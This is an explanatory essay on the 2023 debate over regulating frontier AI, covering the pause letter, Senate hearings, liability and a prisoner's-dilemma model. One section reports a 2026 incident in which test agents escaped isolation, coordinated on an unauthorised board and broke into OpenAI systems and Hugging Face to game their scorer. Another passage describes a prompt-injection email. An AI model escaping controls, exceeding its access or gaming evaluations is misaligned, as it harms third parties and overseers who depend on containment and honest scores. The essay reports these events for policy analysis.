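# Government regulation of frontier AI in 2023: the case for prompt legislation and the role of AI developers in shaping it

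## What was to be regulated, and how the debate began in 2023

Frontier AI regulation means legal rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that train them. Before 2023, most AI policy dealt with particular uses, such as facial recognition or automated hiring. The focus widened after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By January 2023, ChatGPT had more than 100 million users, according to Murray (2023). In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a US Senate subcommittee that the government license the most powerful models, including OpenAI's.

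ChatGPT runs on a foundation model, a model trained on a broad range of data that its owner or customers can then adapt to many tasks. Training usually starts with the simple task of predicting the next word or word fragment in a text, and it produces a model that can translate, summarise, write computer code and answer questions. The same model can support both a tutoring service and a bank's help desk, so it fits poorly under laws that govern one sector at a time. The companies that train these models are called developers, and far more firms only build products on top of them.

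*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations used to train a model, as distinct from the speed at which chips perform them. In the paper's example, an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the period, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so one A100 running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a figure that recurs in the policy debate, would take 10,000 of these chips about a year. The compute used to train the largest models had been growing roughly fourfold every year since 2010.

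Few companies could afford to train a frontier model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the final training run of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $40 million in energy and wear on the hardware, and that buying the hardware cost about $800 million. A newcomer could rent chips from a cloud provider instead, but estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high, on average, as estimates for developers that owned their hardware. For four models that the paper examined closely, researchers and engineers accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the development cost, including their equity. The cost of a leading training run had also grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Altman said at the Senate hearing that only a small number of companies would be able to train "the true frontier models". He saw "benefits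 and danger" in that, and one of the benefits was that a regulator would have fewer companies to watch.

### What "frontier" means

The usual definition of a frontier AI model comes from the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023). The paper describes it as a highly capable foundation model that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Examples of such capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented force, and evading human control by deception. Three of the paper's six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

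Anderljung and colleagues used the word "could" in their definition because many of the precautions they wanted, such as assessing risks before release, have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do. They did not think that any model on the market in mid-2023 had capabilities this dangerous. But developers could not reliably predict when a given ability would appear, so Anderljung and colleagues advised regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models might qualify. The definition excludes narrow programs, such as one that designs toxic molecules. Such a program may be extremely dangerous, but it is not a foundation model, and they would leave it to more targeted law.

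The paper acknowledges that the definition is "lacking in sufficient precision to be used for regulatory purposes". A company needs to know before it starts training whether a law covers the model it is planning. But nobody had a rigorous way to tell in advance whether a planned model would be dangerous, and there was no agreed threshold at which a capability became dangerous enough to regulate. The term "foundation model" is also vague, because it depends on how broad "broad data" must be. Some of the paper's authors preferred a definition that covered any development aimed at new and broad capabilities, so that regulators would not have to judge danger first.

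One way around the problem is to set a threshold for training compute. The paper offers, as an option and not a recommendation, a rule that would treat any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, for example 10²⁶ operations, as potentially dangerous. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, and anyone who can afford that much can probably afford to comply with a rule. But algorithms improve, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable each year. Models can also be refined after the main training run, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that this can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while usually using only about 1 percent as much compute as the main run. They still defend compute as the best first filter available, provided that regulators use it to decide which models to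 examine more closely and rely on tests of the model itself to decide what its developer must do.

### The law in early 2023, and how Congress changes it

In early 2023, no US federal statute dealt with frontier models, but developers still had to obey general law. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices whatever software a company uses. Civil rights statutes forbid discrimination in hiring, lending and housing. Product liability law, which is mostly state law, lets people sue over injuries from defective products, although courts had not settled how far it applies to software, let alone chatbot output.

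*Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record of the Senate Judiciary Committee's May 2023 hearing, shows disagreement over how far existing law already covered AI. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, told senators that a company is already responsible if its reliance on an AI tool leads it to discriminate in granting credit. When Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed letting injured people sue AI companies, Altman asked whether they could not do so already. Hawley replied that he knew of no federal right to sue that was specific to harm from generative AI. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, thought that existing laws left gaps, and he was unsure whether Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from liability for what their users post, also protected chatbots. The general laws they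 were discussing apply mostly after somebody has been harmed, and none of them required a developer to notify the government of a training run or to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

A congressional hearing is a public session at which a House or Senate committee questions witnesses. The one on 16 May 2023 lasted just under three hours. The subcommittee's leaders made opening statements, the three witnesses read prepared remarks under oath, and then each senator had seven minutes for questions. Senators sent further questions in writing, and outside groups submitted letters for the record. The subcommittee had no bill before it and held no vote. A hearing lets legislators learn about a subject and signal their intentions, and it gives witnesses a chance to influence both.

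To become a statute, an idea must first be introduced as a bill by a member of Congress. The chamber's leaders refer the bill to a committee, which may hold hearings, amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Most bills die at this stage. The House and the Senate must then pass identical texts, and in the Senate opponents can usually block a bill unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber. Often an agency must still write detailed rules before anything changes for companies. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, reminded the May hearing that the Senate's founders meant it to "slow things down". A week earlier his committee had unanimously approved four bills on the abuse of children through social media, an issue he said had gone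 almost two decades without attention, but the bills had not yet gone beyond the committee.

Governments also have instruments that are quicker than legislation but weaker. In an executive order, the president directs federal agencies to use only powers that the Constitution or an existing statute already provides. The order needs no vote in Congress, but the next president can revoke it. A voluntary commitment is weaker still, because it is a company's public promise to do something that no statute requires. Only a statute can set up a new licensing agency and impose new duties on every developer, with penalties for breaching them. It stays in force until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down.

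All three instruments appear in the chronology of the period, though the only broad AI statute in sight was European:

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter calling for a pause.
- **16 May 2023:** Altman, Montgomery and Marcus testify before the Senate subcommittee.
- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction risk.
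- **14 June 2023:** The European Parliament adopts its negotiating position on the EU AI Act.
- **July 2023:** Anderljung and colleagues publish their definition of frontier AI.
- **21 July 2023:** Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- **30 October 2023:** President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- **1–2 November 2023:** Britain hosts an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
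- **8 December 2023:** EU negotiators reach a political deal on the AI Act.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Two short texts did much to shape the debate. The first, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to a pause quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols for independent auditors to check.

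The letter did not ask for a halt to all AI research or the withdrawal of products already on sale. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter*, published on 31 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute conceded that "more powerful than GPT-4" had no exact meaning and suggested a limit on training compute as a workable substitute. Anderljung and colleagues suggested the same measure in July.

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March (Kahn, 2023), and the Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Elon Musk; Marcus; and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-model developer Stability AI. The published list of prominent signatories includes three DeepMind researchers, but not the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, a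 rival developer founded by former OpenAI staff. Pranksters added some false names to the early list after the text leaked.

The letter called for both a pause and regulation. A pause forbids an activity for a fixed time, however careful the developer is, while regulation lets it continue under conditions that have no expiry date. The letter listed its regulatory requests separately, to be pursued "in parallel": new authorities dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power, auditing and certification, and liability for harm. The institute accepted that these would take longer than six months. A compulsory moratorium, the letter's fallback, would probably have needed its own statute and so have faced the same slow procedure as the regulatory requests.

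At the May hearing Hawley asked each witness whether the signatories were right. Altman said that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, that it was not training GPT-5, and that it had no plans to start within six months. By this account, OpenAI would have lost little by agreeing to a pause. Altman said the important things were audits, adversarial testing and safety standards that a model must meet, "not a calendar-clock pause", and he questioned what would happen once the six months ended. That is a fair objection to a pause alone, but the letter called for protocols to be written during the pause. Hawley pressed Montgomery on this point, and she said she doubted that a pause was practical.

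Marcus had signed the letter but said he took it "spiritually, not literally". He favoured a moratorium on deployment that would let research continue. No company would release a system to something like 100 million people until it had made a good safety case, meaning an argument backed by evidence that the product is safe enough. This is closer to regulation than to a pause, since the restriction would lift once the developer met a standard. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, warned that foreign adversaries would not stop. Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey said, "Nobody's pausing." Marcus agreed and added that he had signed to draw attention to the problem.

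Other signatories felt much the same. For *Why They're Worried*, a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Many wanted to prod regulators or alert the public, and some hoped to give developers an excuse to slow down. The sample is small and, as Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge, biased, but the findings fit what Marcus told the Senate. They suggest that many supporters saw the letter as a way of putting AI on the political agenda. It is hard to say whether the letter succeeded. In September the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) pointed to congressional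 hearings, White House meetings and a stronger EU draft law since March. But these developments also followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, and work on the EU law had begun two years before the letter.

The second text was a single sentence, published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not propose a pause, a law or an agency. The *Statement on AI Risk* explains that experts found it hard to voice their gravest worries, and that a short text would make this easier and show how many others shared those worries.

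That made it possible for the leading developers to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner. Bengio, Russell and Mostaque had now signed both texts. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but nobody from the leadership of Meta, Facebook's owner and another large developer, did. The heads of three leading AI companies had thus endorsed the claim that their field might endanger human survival, without committing to any particular rule.

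## Why government should intervene at all

The extinction statement left open who should reduce the risk. The usual argument for government intervention is that frontier models may cause severe harm, and their developers would not bear all of it. A developer that is cautious alone loses ground to competitors, and its promise of restraint cannot bind a rival that refuses to make the same promise. On this view, the state therefore has to set and enforce rules. Critics in 2023 disputed each step of this argument.

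### Three problems with frontier models

Anderljung and colleagues support the claim about severe harm with three problems, which they call unexpected capabilities, deployment safety and proliferation.

The unexpected capabilities problem arises partly because a particular skill can appear suddenly, even though a model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add computing power and data. Researchers had reported such jumps in modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, though others disputed that the jumps were real. A foundation model can also attempt so many tasks that nobody can test them all, and its abilities keep growing after release. Customers fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. Users discover better ways of asking, such as telling the model to reason step by step, and programmers connect it to search engines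 and other tools. A developer may therefore test a model in good faith, release it, and learn a year later that it can do something dangerous.

The deployment safety problem is that a developer who knows what a model can do may still be unable to make it safe to release. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get round the refusals. Attackers can also hide instructions in material that a model will read. In one of the paper's examples, an email looks harmless to its recipient but contains text that directs an AI email assistant to send out the recipient's private data. Harm also often depends on circumstances that the developer cannot see, such as whether persuasive copy is meant for a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

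Proliferation is a problem because few companies could afford to train an advanced model, but running one cost very little, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. Capabilities spread through open release, imitation and theft. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers access to a language model called LLaMA. Within a week, people had posted its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. The next month, Stanford researchers used the output of an OpenAI model to turn LLaMA into an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. Copying could also take much longer. About two years passed between DeepMind's announcement of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the open release of a similar program by other researchers. Anderljung and colleagues warn that their examples may not be typical and that some are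 harmless. They also regard open release as a public good for most models, although nobody can recall weights once they are public.

The three problems make one another worse. A developer cannot guard against an ability it does not know about, and by the time it finds out, criminals or hostile governments may have copies of the model. So Anderljung and colleagues think that rules for particular sectors, such as policing or power grids, would miss some of the gravest risks, and that regulation has to extend to training and testing. A dangerous capability would therefore be hard to foresee and contain, but this does not establish that one will arrive. For that, the paper relied on forecasts of continued progress.

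### Present harms and future ones

The pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing. They named the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes one of them, Margaret Mitchell: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

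They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds". In their view, it exaggerates what the products can do and shifts responsibility from companies to machines, when the people who build the products should be accountable.

All of this is consistent with supporting government intervention. Gebru and colleagues wanted the law to make companies document and disclose their training data and model architectures, and to hold them accountable for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected, including gig workers, artists and migrants, to have a say. They concluded that the state must act because of harms that had already happened, which are a firmer basis for action than a forecast.

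Supporters of frontier regulation mostly replied that a legislature could deal with both. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published in June 2023, placed catastrophes on the same spectrum as discrimination and concentrated power, and proposed a single regulatory framework, based on human rights, for all of them. The Future of Life Institute made a similar argument in July. Aguirre (2023), in *US Senate Hearing ‘Oversight of AI’*, asked Congress for audits of bias as well as licences for powerful systems and the legal means to impose a pause.

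Whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms is an empirical question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into steps and finds gaps between them. One step is that such talk drives hype and investment, which then crowd out other concerns, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), cites a study by Hoes and Gilardi in which people exposed to accounts of existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms.

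That is decent evidence about individuals but weaker evidence about legislatures, which are limited more by time than by concern. A committee that spends a session on licensing frontier models can't spend it on hiring software. The same review does not settle the effect on funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The two camps made demands that were compatible in principle, and disagreed mainly about which would come first.

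### Andreessen's case against new law

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm a16z invests in AI companies, rejected both kinds of worry in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called the idea that AI might decide to kill people "a profound category error", arguing that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it has no goals because it is not alive. He also complained that people who believe in catastrophe could not say what observation would prove them wrong.

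Andreessen accepted one of the standard fears, that AI would help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. But breaking into computers, robbing banks and making biological weapons are already crimes, and he knew of no proposed misuse of AI that was legal. He proposed enforcing those laws and giving defenders the same technology. He thought stopping the spread of AI would take a police state, because anyone can learn to build it from free courses and published code.

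Bengio replied that a system can pursue a goal without being alive. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward for certain results and learns to bring them about. A project called Auto-GPT had already shown how easily programmers could turn a chatbot into a crude goal-seeking agent. Bengio agreed that AI could help defenders, but said they would first need safe AI and that he would not rely on AI alone.

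Andreessen's request for a test is more convincing than his reliance on criminal law, since nobody had yet agreed on when a model became dangerous. Like the other general laws of the period, criminal law applies mostly after the harm is done. It deters people who fear arrest, but a foreign government's hackers may not. It is also poorly suited to cases where no human intended the crime.

### Who pays for the harm

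Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. For example, a developer sells access to a model, a customer uses it to attack a hospital's computers, and the hospital bears the loss. If the developer never has to pay for such losses, it has too little reason to prevent them. Anderljung and colleagues describe guardrails as a way to keep innovation from imposing excessive externalities on society.

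Opponents of new regulation can reply that society already has ways to make developers pay for the harm they cause. If a hospital harmed by an AI system can sue and win, the developer has a financial reason to take care, and no agency needs to tell it how. Developers also have a reputation to protect, because customers leave a careless supplier. This is a good answer for many ordinary harms. For example, a bank will notice if its chatbot gives customers wrong balances, and it can buy a different one.

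Lawsuits work less well when the victim cannot tell which model an attacker used, or cannot prove that the developer was careless. They also fail when the damage exceeds what the company owns. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer worth $20 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the owners can lose no more than the value of the company, so their expected loss is $200 million. Society would therefore gain from a $1 billion safeguard that removed the risk entirely, but the shareholders would lose money on it.

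A catastrophe would harm developers too, so they have some reason to prevent one. But they would bear only a small part of the loss, while keeping much of the profit from taking the risk. Compulsory insurance could reduce this imbalance, but requiring it would itself be government intervention. Liability is therefore a serious alternative for moderate harms but a poor one for the extreme harms that the definition of frontier AI concerns.

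### Competition as a game

Bengio lists competition between AI companies, alongside arms races, as a case where each party's incentives work against the common good. A small game shows how that can happen even if every developer would prefer a safer industry. Two developers, A and B, each choose between caution and speed. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, using illustrative numbers.

| | B is cautious | B goes fast |
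|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is cautious, A earns 3 by being cautious too and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A earns 1 by being cautious and 2 by going fast. So A does better by going fast whatever B does, or in game theory terms, going fast "dominates". B faces the same choice. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, both go fast and earn 2 each, though each would have earned 3 if both had been cautious.

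If the state imposes a penalty of 1.5 on going fast, a fast developer earns 2.5 against a cautious rival, less than the 3 for caution, and 0.5 against a fast one, less than the 1 for caution. Caution is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so both developers choose it, earn 3 and pay no penalty. Any expected penalty above 1 has the same effect, so if the regulator catches only half of all violations, the fine has to be more than 2. A company could therefore sincerely ask for a law that restrains it, because each developer earns 3 with the law in force, compared with 2 without it.

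The result fails if the law does not reach B, which then goes fast as before. A still faces the penalty of 1.5, so it would earn 1 for caution and 0.5 for speed, and it stays cautious. B earns 4, and A is worse off than with no law, when it would have earned 2. Andreessen made this argument about China. He thought that Chinese dominance in AI was the greatest risk and that the West should develop and adopt the technology as fast as it could. A defender of regulation can answer that one reckless developer may be less dangerous than two, and that the table includes only the developers' payoffs. But a national law does not meet the objection without some agreement with the foreign rival or leverage over it.

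The payoffs are also open to dispute. If customers shun reckless companies, going fast against a cautious rival might earn 2.5 instead of 4. Each company would then do best by matching its rival, so a promise that both believed might be enough to keep them safe. If customers punished recklessness so heavily that going fast always earned less than caution, neither a promise nor a law would be needed. Developers also compete repeatedly, which gives each a chance to punish a rival that cheats. The case for a law therefore depends on how well the market rewards safety, which is limited by how much of that safety customers can observe.

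By 2026 many people inside the companies were describing their position in much these terms. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes its request that the US government "support an international effort" to build the tools for pacing AI development deliberately. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The effort's international scope matters because it bears on the weak point in the game. Such testimony is not proof, since a company that wants to carry on has good reason to blame its rivals. Still, the signatories were asking for help to slow down if it became necessary, which suggests they doubted their employers could easily do so alone.

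### The break-in at Hugging Face

A few weeks earlier, an incident at OpenAI had tested several of these arguments. The company was measuring how well some of its models could attack software. The models worked as agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped those controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others.

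METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some joined in even though they had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

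This incident counts against Andreessen's claim that software has no goals, because the agents worked for days towards a better score by means that no human had chosen, whatever went on inside them. It also supports Anderljung and colleagues on unexpected capabilities and on the need for rules that apply before release, since the model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI never intended to release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that Anthropic and Meta have both since reported that some of their models hacked real systems during testing. The damage in the OpenAI incident was far from catastrophic. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. The incident is good evidence that developers can lose control of their models, but only indirect evidence of how bad the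 consequences could be.

Gebru and colleagues could fairly point out that people made the decisions that mattered. OpenAI ran these tests without some of the safeguards it used in its products, because it wanted to find out what the models could do. It later found that the ordinary ChatGPT settings could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. It also estimated that its existing monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. One internal team had seen agents gain forbidden internet access as early as late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not grasp what it meant. OpenAI's customers thus had better protection than a bystander did, as the externality argument predicts, though one incident cannot show that cost was the reason.

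The episode is mixed evidence for voluntary restraint. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, two days after its own alarm went off. It paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold, at what it called significant cost. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". OpenAI slowed down alone, which no developer would do in the game above. But it did so after the harm, and it decided for itself what to stop and when to start again.

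The investigation also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. METR spent six days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of its own infrastructure, and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was redacted, and that OpenAI twice invited the team back to see more. It also admits that fear of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders affected some of its editing decisions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about that. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

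OpenAI cooperated, but if it had refused, METR could not have forced the company to give it access. A regulator might not have prevented the break-in either, because the agents used previously unknown software flaws and officials might have missed the early signs, as OpenAI's managers did. The incident is a better argument for legally requiring developers to monitor internal tests, report incidents and admit investigators than for believing that a government agency would have foreseen the break-in.

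### Whether the rules must come from the state

Someone who accepts that companies have the wrong incentives may still doubt that officials would do better. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, grants much of the case for intervention but expects a central regulator to adapt too slowly. He accepts that harmful uses of AI can spread quickly because software is easy to copy, and that researchers do not fully understand how the models work or how to control them. He also thinks that rules on particular uses are not enough and can themselves become onerous.

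Ball's alternative is for government to authorise and oversee several competing private bodies, which would certify developers that chose to join. In return, those developers would be protected from tort lawsuits (civil claims for damages) over their customers' misuse of their models. In the game, this replaces the penalty for going fast with a reward for caution, and any reward above 1 would work equally well. But the reward is worth only as much as the lawsuits it prevents, so developers with little to fear from the courts have little reason to join, and any that stay out face only existing law. The scheme would also need a statute, because companies cannot grant themselves immunity from lawsuits.

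## Why legislate early, and the case for waiting

Someone could accept that frontier AI needs a statute and still think Congress should wait. Whether it should act now depends on how much legislators know and whether they can correct a mistaken law later.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. An old rule may still apply to products it no longer fits, or a new product may have no rule at all. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites a count of more than 150 federal AI bills in the Congress that sat from January 2023 to January 2025. Any bill that has not passed when a two-year Congress ends lapses and has to be reintroduced.

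In 1980 David Collingridge, a British historian of science, pointed out a difficulty with regulating a technology early. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, restates it as a formal dilemma. While a technology is young, society can change it cheaply but does not know enough about its effects to say what to change. Once the effects are plain, other technologies have come to depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the harm from leaded petrol.

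Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless, so he advised people to make decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and undone easily. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that someone who can predict nothing cannot tell how much to spend on it. In his view knowledge comes by degrees, so a government is rarely either wholly ignorant or too late to act. His view fits AI in 2023. Nobody knew when a model would become dangerous, but researchers had already listed the abilities they feared, and OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities before releasing it.

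The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with forty years of environmental and safety regulation, and concludes that the problem is real but seldom crippling. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before governments made manufacturers reduce emissions, but the rules did catch up, partly because new engines emit familiar pollutants. Civil aviation and nuclear power were harder to analyse, but a limited number of competent organisations ran them and could build in several layers of protection. The hardest cases include technologies whose capabilities are diffuse and loosely defined, a description that fits foundation models. Frontier developers were few, like nuclear operators, but their models, unlike reactors, can be copied onto a hard drive.

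The article adds that catching up late counts as success only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. This is probably the best argument for legislating early on frontier AI, since a later law cannot recall published weights or undo an epidemic. Political attention may also fade. Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota warned in July 2023 that bipartisan cooperation on AI could decay into inaction, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. IBM's Montgomery, who opposed a new agency, had told senators in May that a period of public attention was the right time to build guardrails.

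### The comparison with social media

Senators argued for speed mostly because they regretted acting too late on social media. "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media," Blumenthal said at the Senate Judiciary Committee's May hearing. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware said Congress must not be as late again, because he expected the consequences of generative AI to be larger "by orders of magnitude". Marcus agreed that acting slowly had let bad decisions become locked in. In July, Hawley said that Google, Microsoft and Meta were prominent in both social media and AI, and that he had seen "absolutely zero movement" towards putting meaningful technology bills before the full Senate.

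Much of the regret concerned Section 230, the 1996 liability shield for websites. Under it, courts can't treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and the service can remove material in good faith without becoming liable. Congress passed it after a New York court ruled in 1995 that a company could sue an online service over a user's post, partly because the service moderated its message boards. Section 230 does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims.

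Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina compared a website with this protection to a billboard company that displays somebody else's slander. He then described a mother who complains three times that people are using an app to bully her child. The app's terms of use promise to prevent bullying, but the company does not respond, the child kills herself, and the mother cannot sue. Graham asked the witnesses whether they agreed that this must not happen again with AI, and Altman said yes.

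Section 230, however, is a poor example of legislating too late. Congress passed it eight years before Facebook existed, for an internet of message boards and small websites. Durbin recalled that the aim at the time was to give a new industry some breathing space. The early law then proved hard to change. Klobuchar came close to this point when she said that Congress had acted "for maybe good reasons at the time and then didn't do anything". The history supports writing laws that Congress will have to revisit at least as much as it supports writing them quickly. The senators also did not show that a social media law passed in, say, 2006 would have been good.

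Klobuchar's team had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and the tweet directed voters to an invented address, 1234 Elm Street. Altman replied, "This is not social media." ChatGPT helps one person write something that the person can check or change, and a false message spreads only if someone posts it elsewhere. OpenAI could also detect a user generating such tweets in bulk. Altman had told Hawley earlier that OpenAI did not depend on advertising and was not trying to make people use its products more.

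He was right that the two technologies work differently. People find a social network hard to leave because their friends are on it, while a ChatGPT user could switch to a competitor in minutes. Marcus drew a legal distinction between reproducing content and generating it, and Altman told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming protection under Section 230. But these differences affect what a law should contain more than when Congress should pass it. OpenAI's monitoring and its lack of advertising were company policies, which it could change without outside approval.

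### Amodei's growth arithmetic

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) gave the Senate figures for how fast AI was advancing. He roughly measured the power of an AI system by multiplying three quantities. The number of chips used to train a model was growing 2- to 5-fold a year. The speed of those chips was doubling every one to two years. Algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year, so the same computation produced better results.

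Doubling every two years is growth by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, each year. The combined annual growth factor is therefore 2 × 1.41 × 2 ≈ 5.7 at the low rates and 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 at the high rates, and this growth compounds from year to year.

| | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low rates** | 5.7 times | 32 times | 181 times |
| **High rates** | 20 times | 400 times | 8,000 times |

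Amodei urged senators to set policy for the technology as it would be in two to three years. His figures imply anywhere from 32-fold to 8,000-fold growth over that period, and most of the difference between the yearly rates comes from the number of chips. Past growth suggests the lower half of that range. His figures for chip numbers and speed imply that training compute grows 2.8- to 10-fold a year, while Heim and Koessler put the actual rate since 2010 at about fourfold. If algorithms also double in efficiency each year, total growth is 8-fold a year, or 64-fold over a two-year Congress.

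These numbers measure what goes into a model, adjusted for how well the algorithms use it, so a 32-fold increase does not make a model 32 times as clever. If, for illustration, a model's prediction error is proportional to the input raised to the power −0.05, a 32-fold increase cuts the error by about 16 percent and an 8,000-fold increase by about 36 percent. A modest fall in average error may bring a dangerous new skill or nothing of importance, and legislators cannot tell from the arithmetic which to expect. The arithmetic also depends on the three trends continuing, as Amodei expected, and on developers being able to keep paying for the chips.

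Still, he was right that the technology would soon look very different, and a law drafted around the chatbots of 2023 would have been written for a product that was soon out of date. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024, reports that the company's Claude 2 model solved 1.96 percent of the real programming problems in SWE-bench in October 2023, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49 percent a year later. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies by June 2026.

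### The biological forecast

Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether language models could help people cause biological harm. Some of the necessary steps require specialist knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and the models of 2023 could supply part of it, though "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of it unless developers and governments put suitable guardrails in place.

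In his spoken statement at the hearing, recorded in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Amodei gave the forecast without that condition, making no mention of guardrails. Blumenthal had already said that some witnesses put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and possibly less. Together, these statements presented a conditional estimate of risk as something close to a date.

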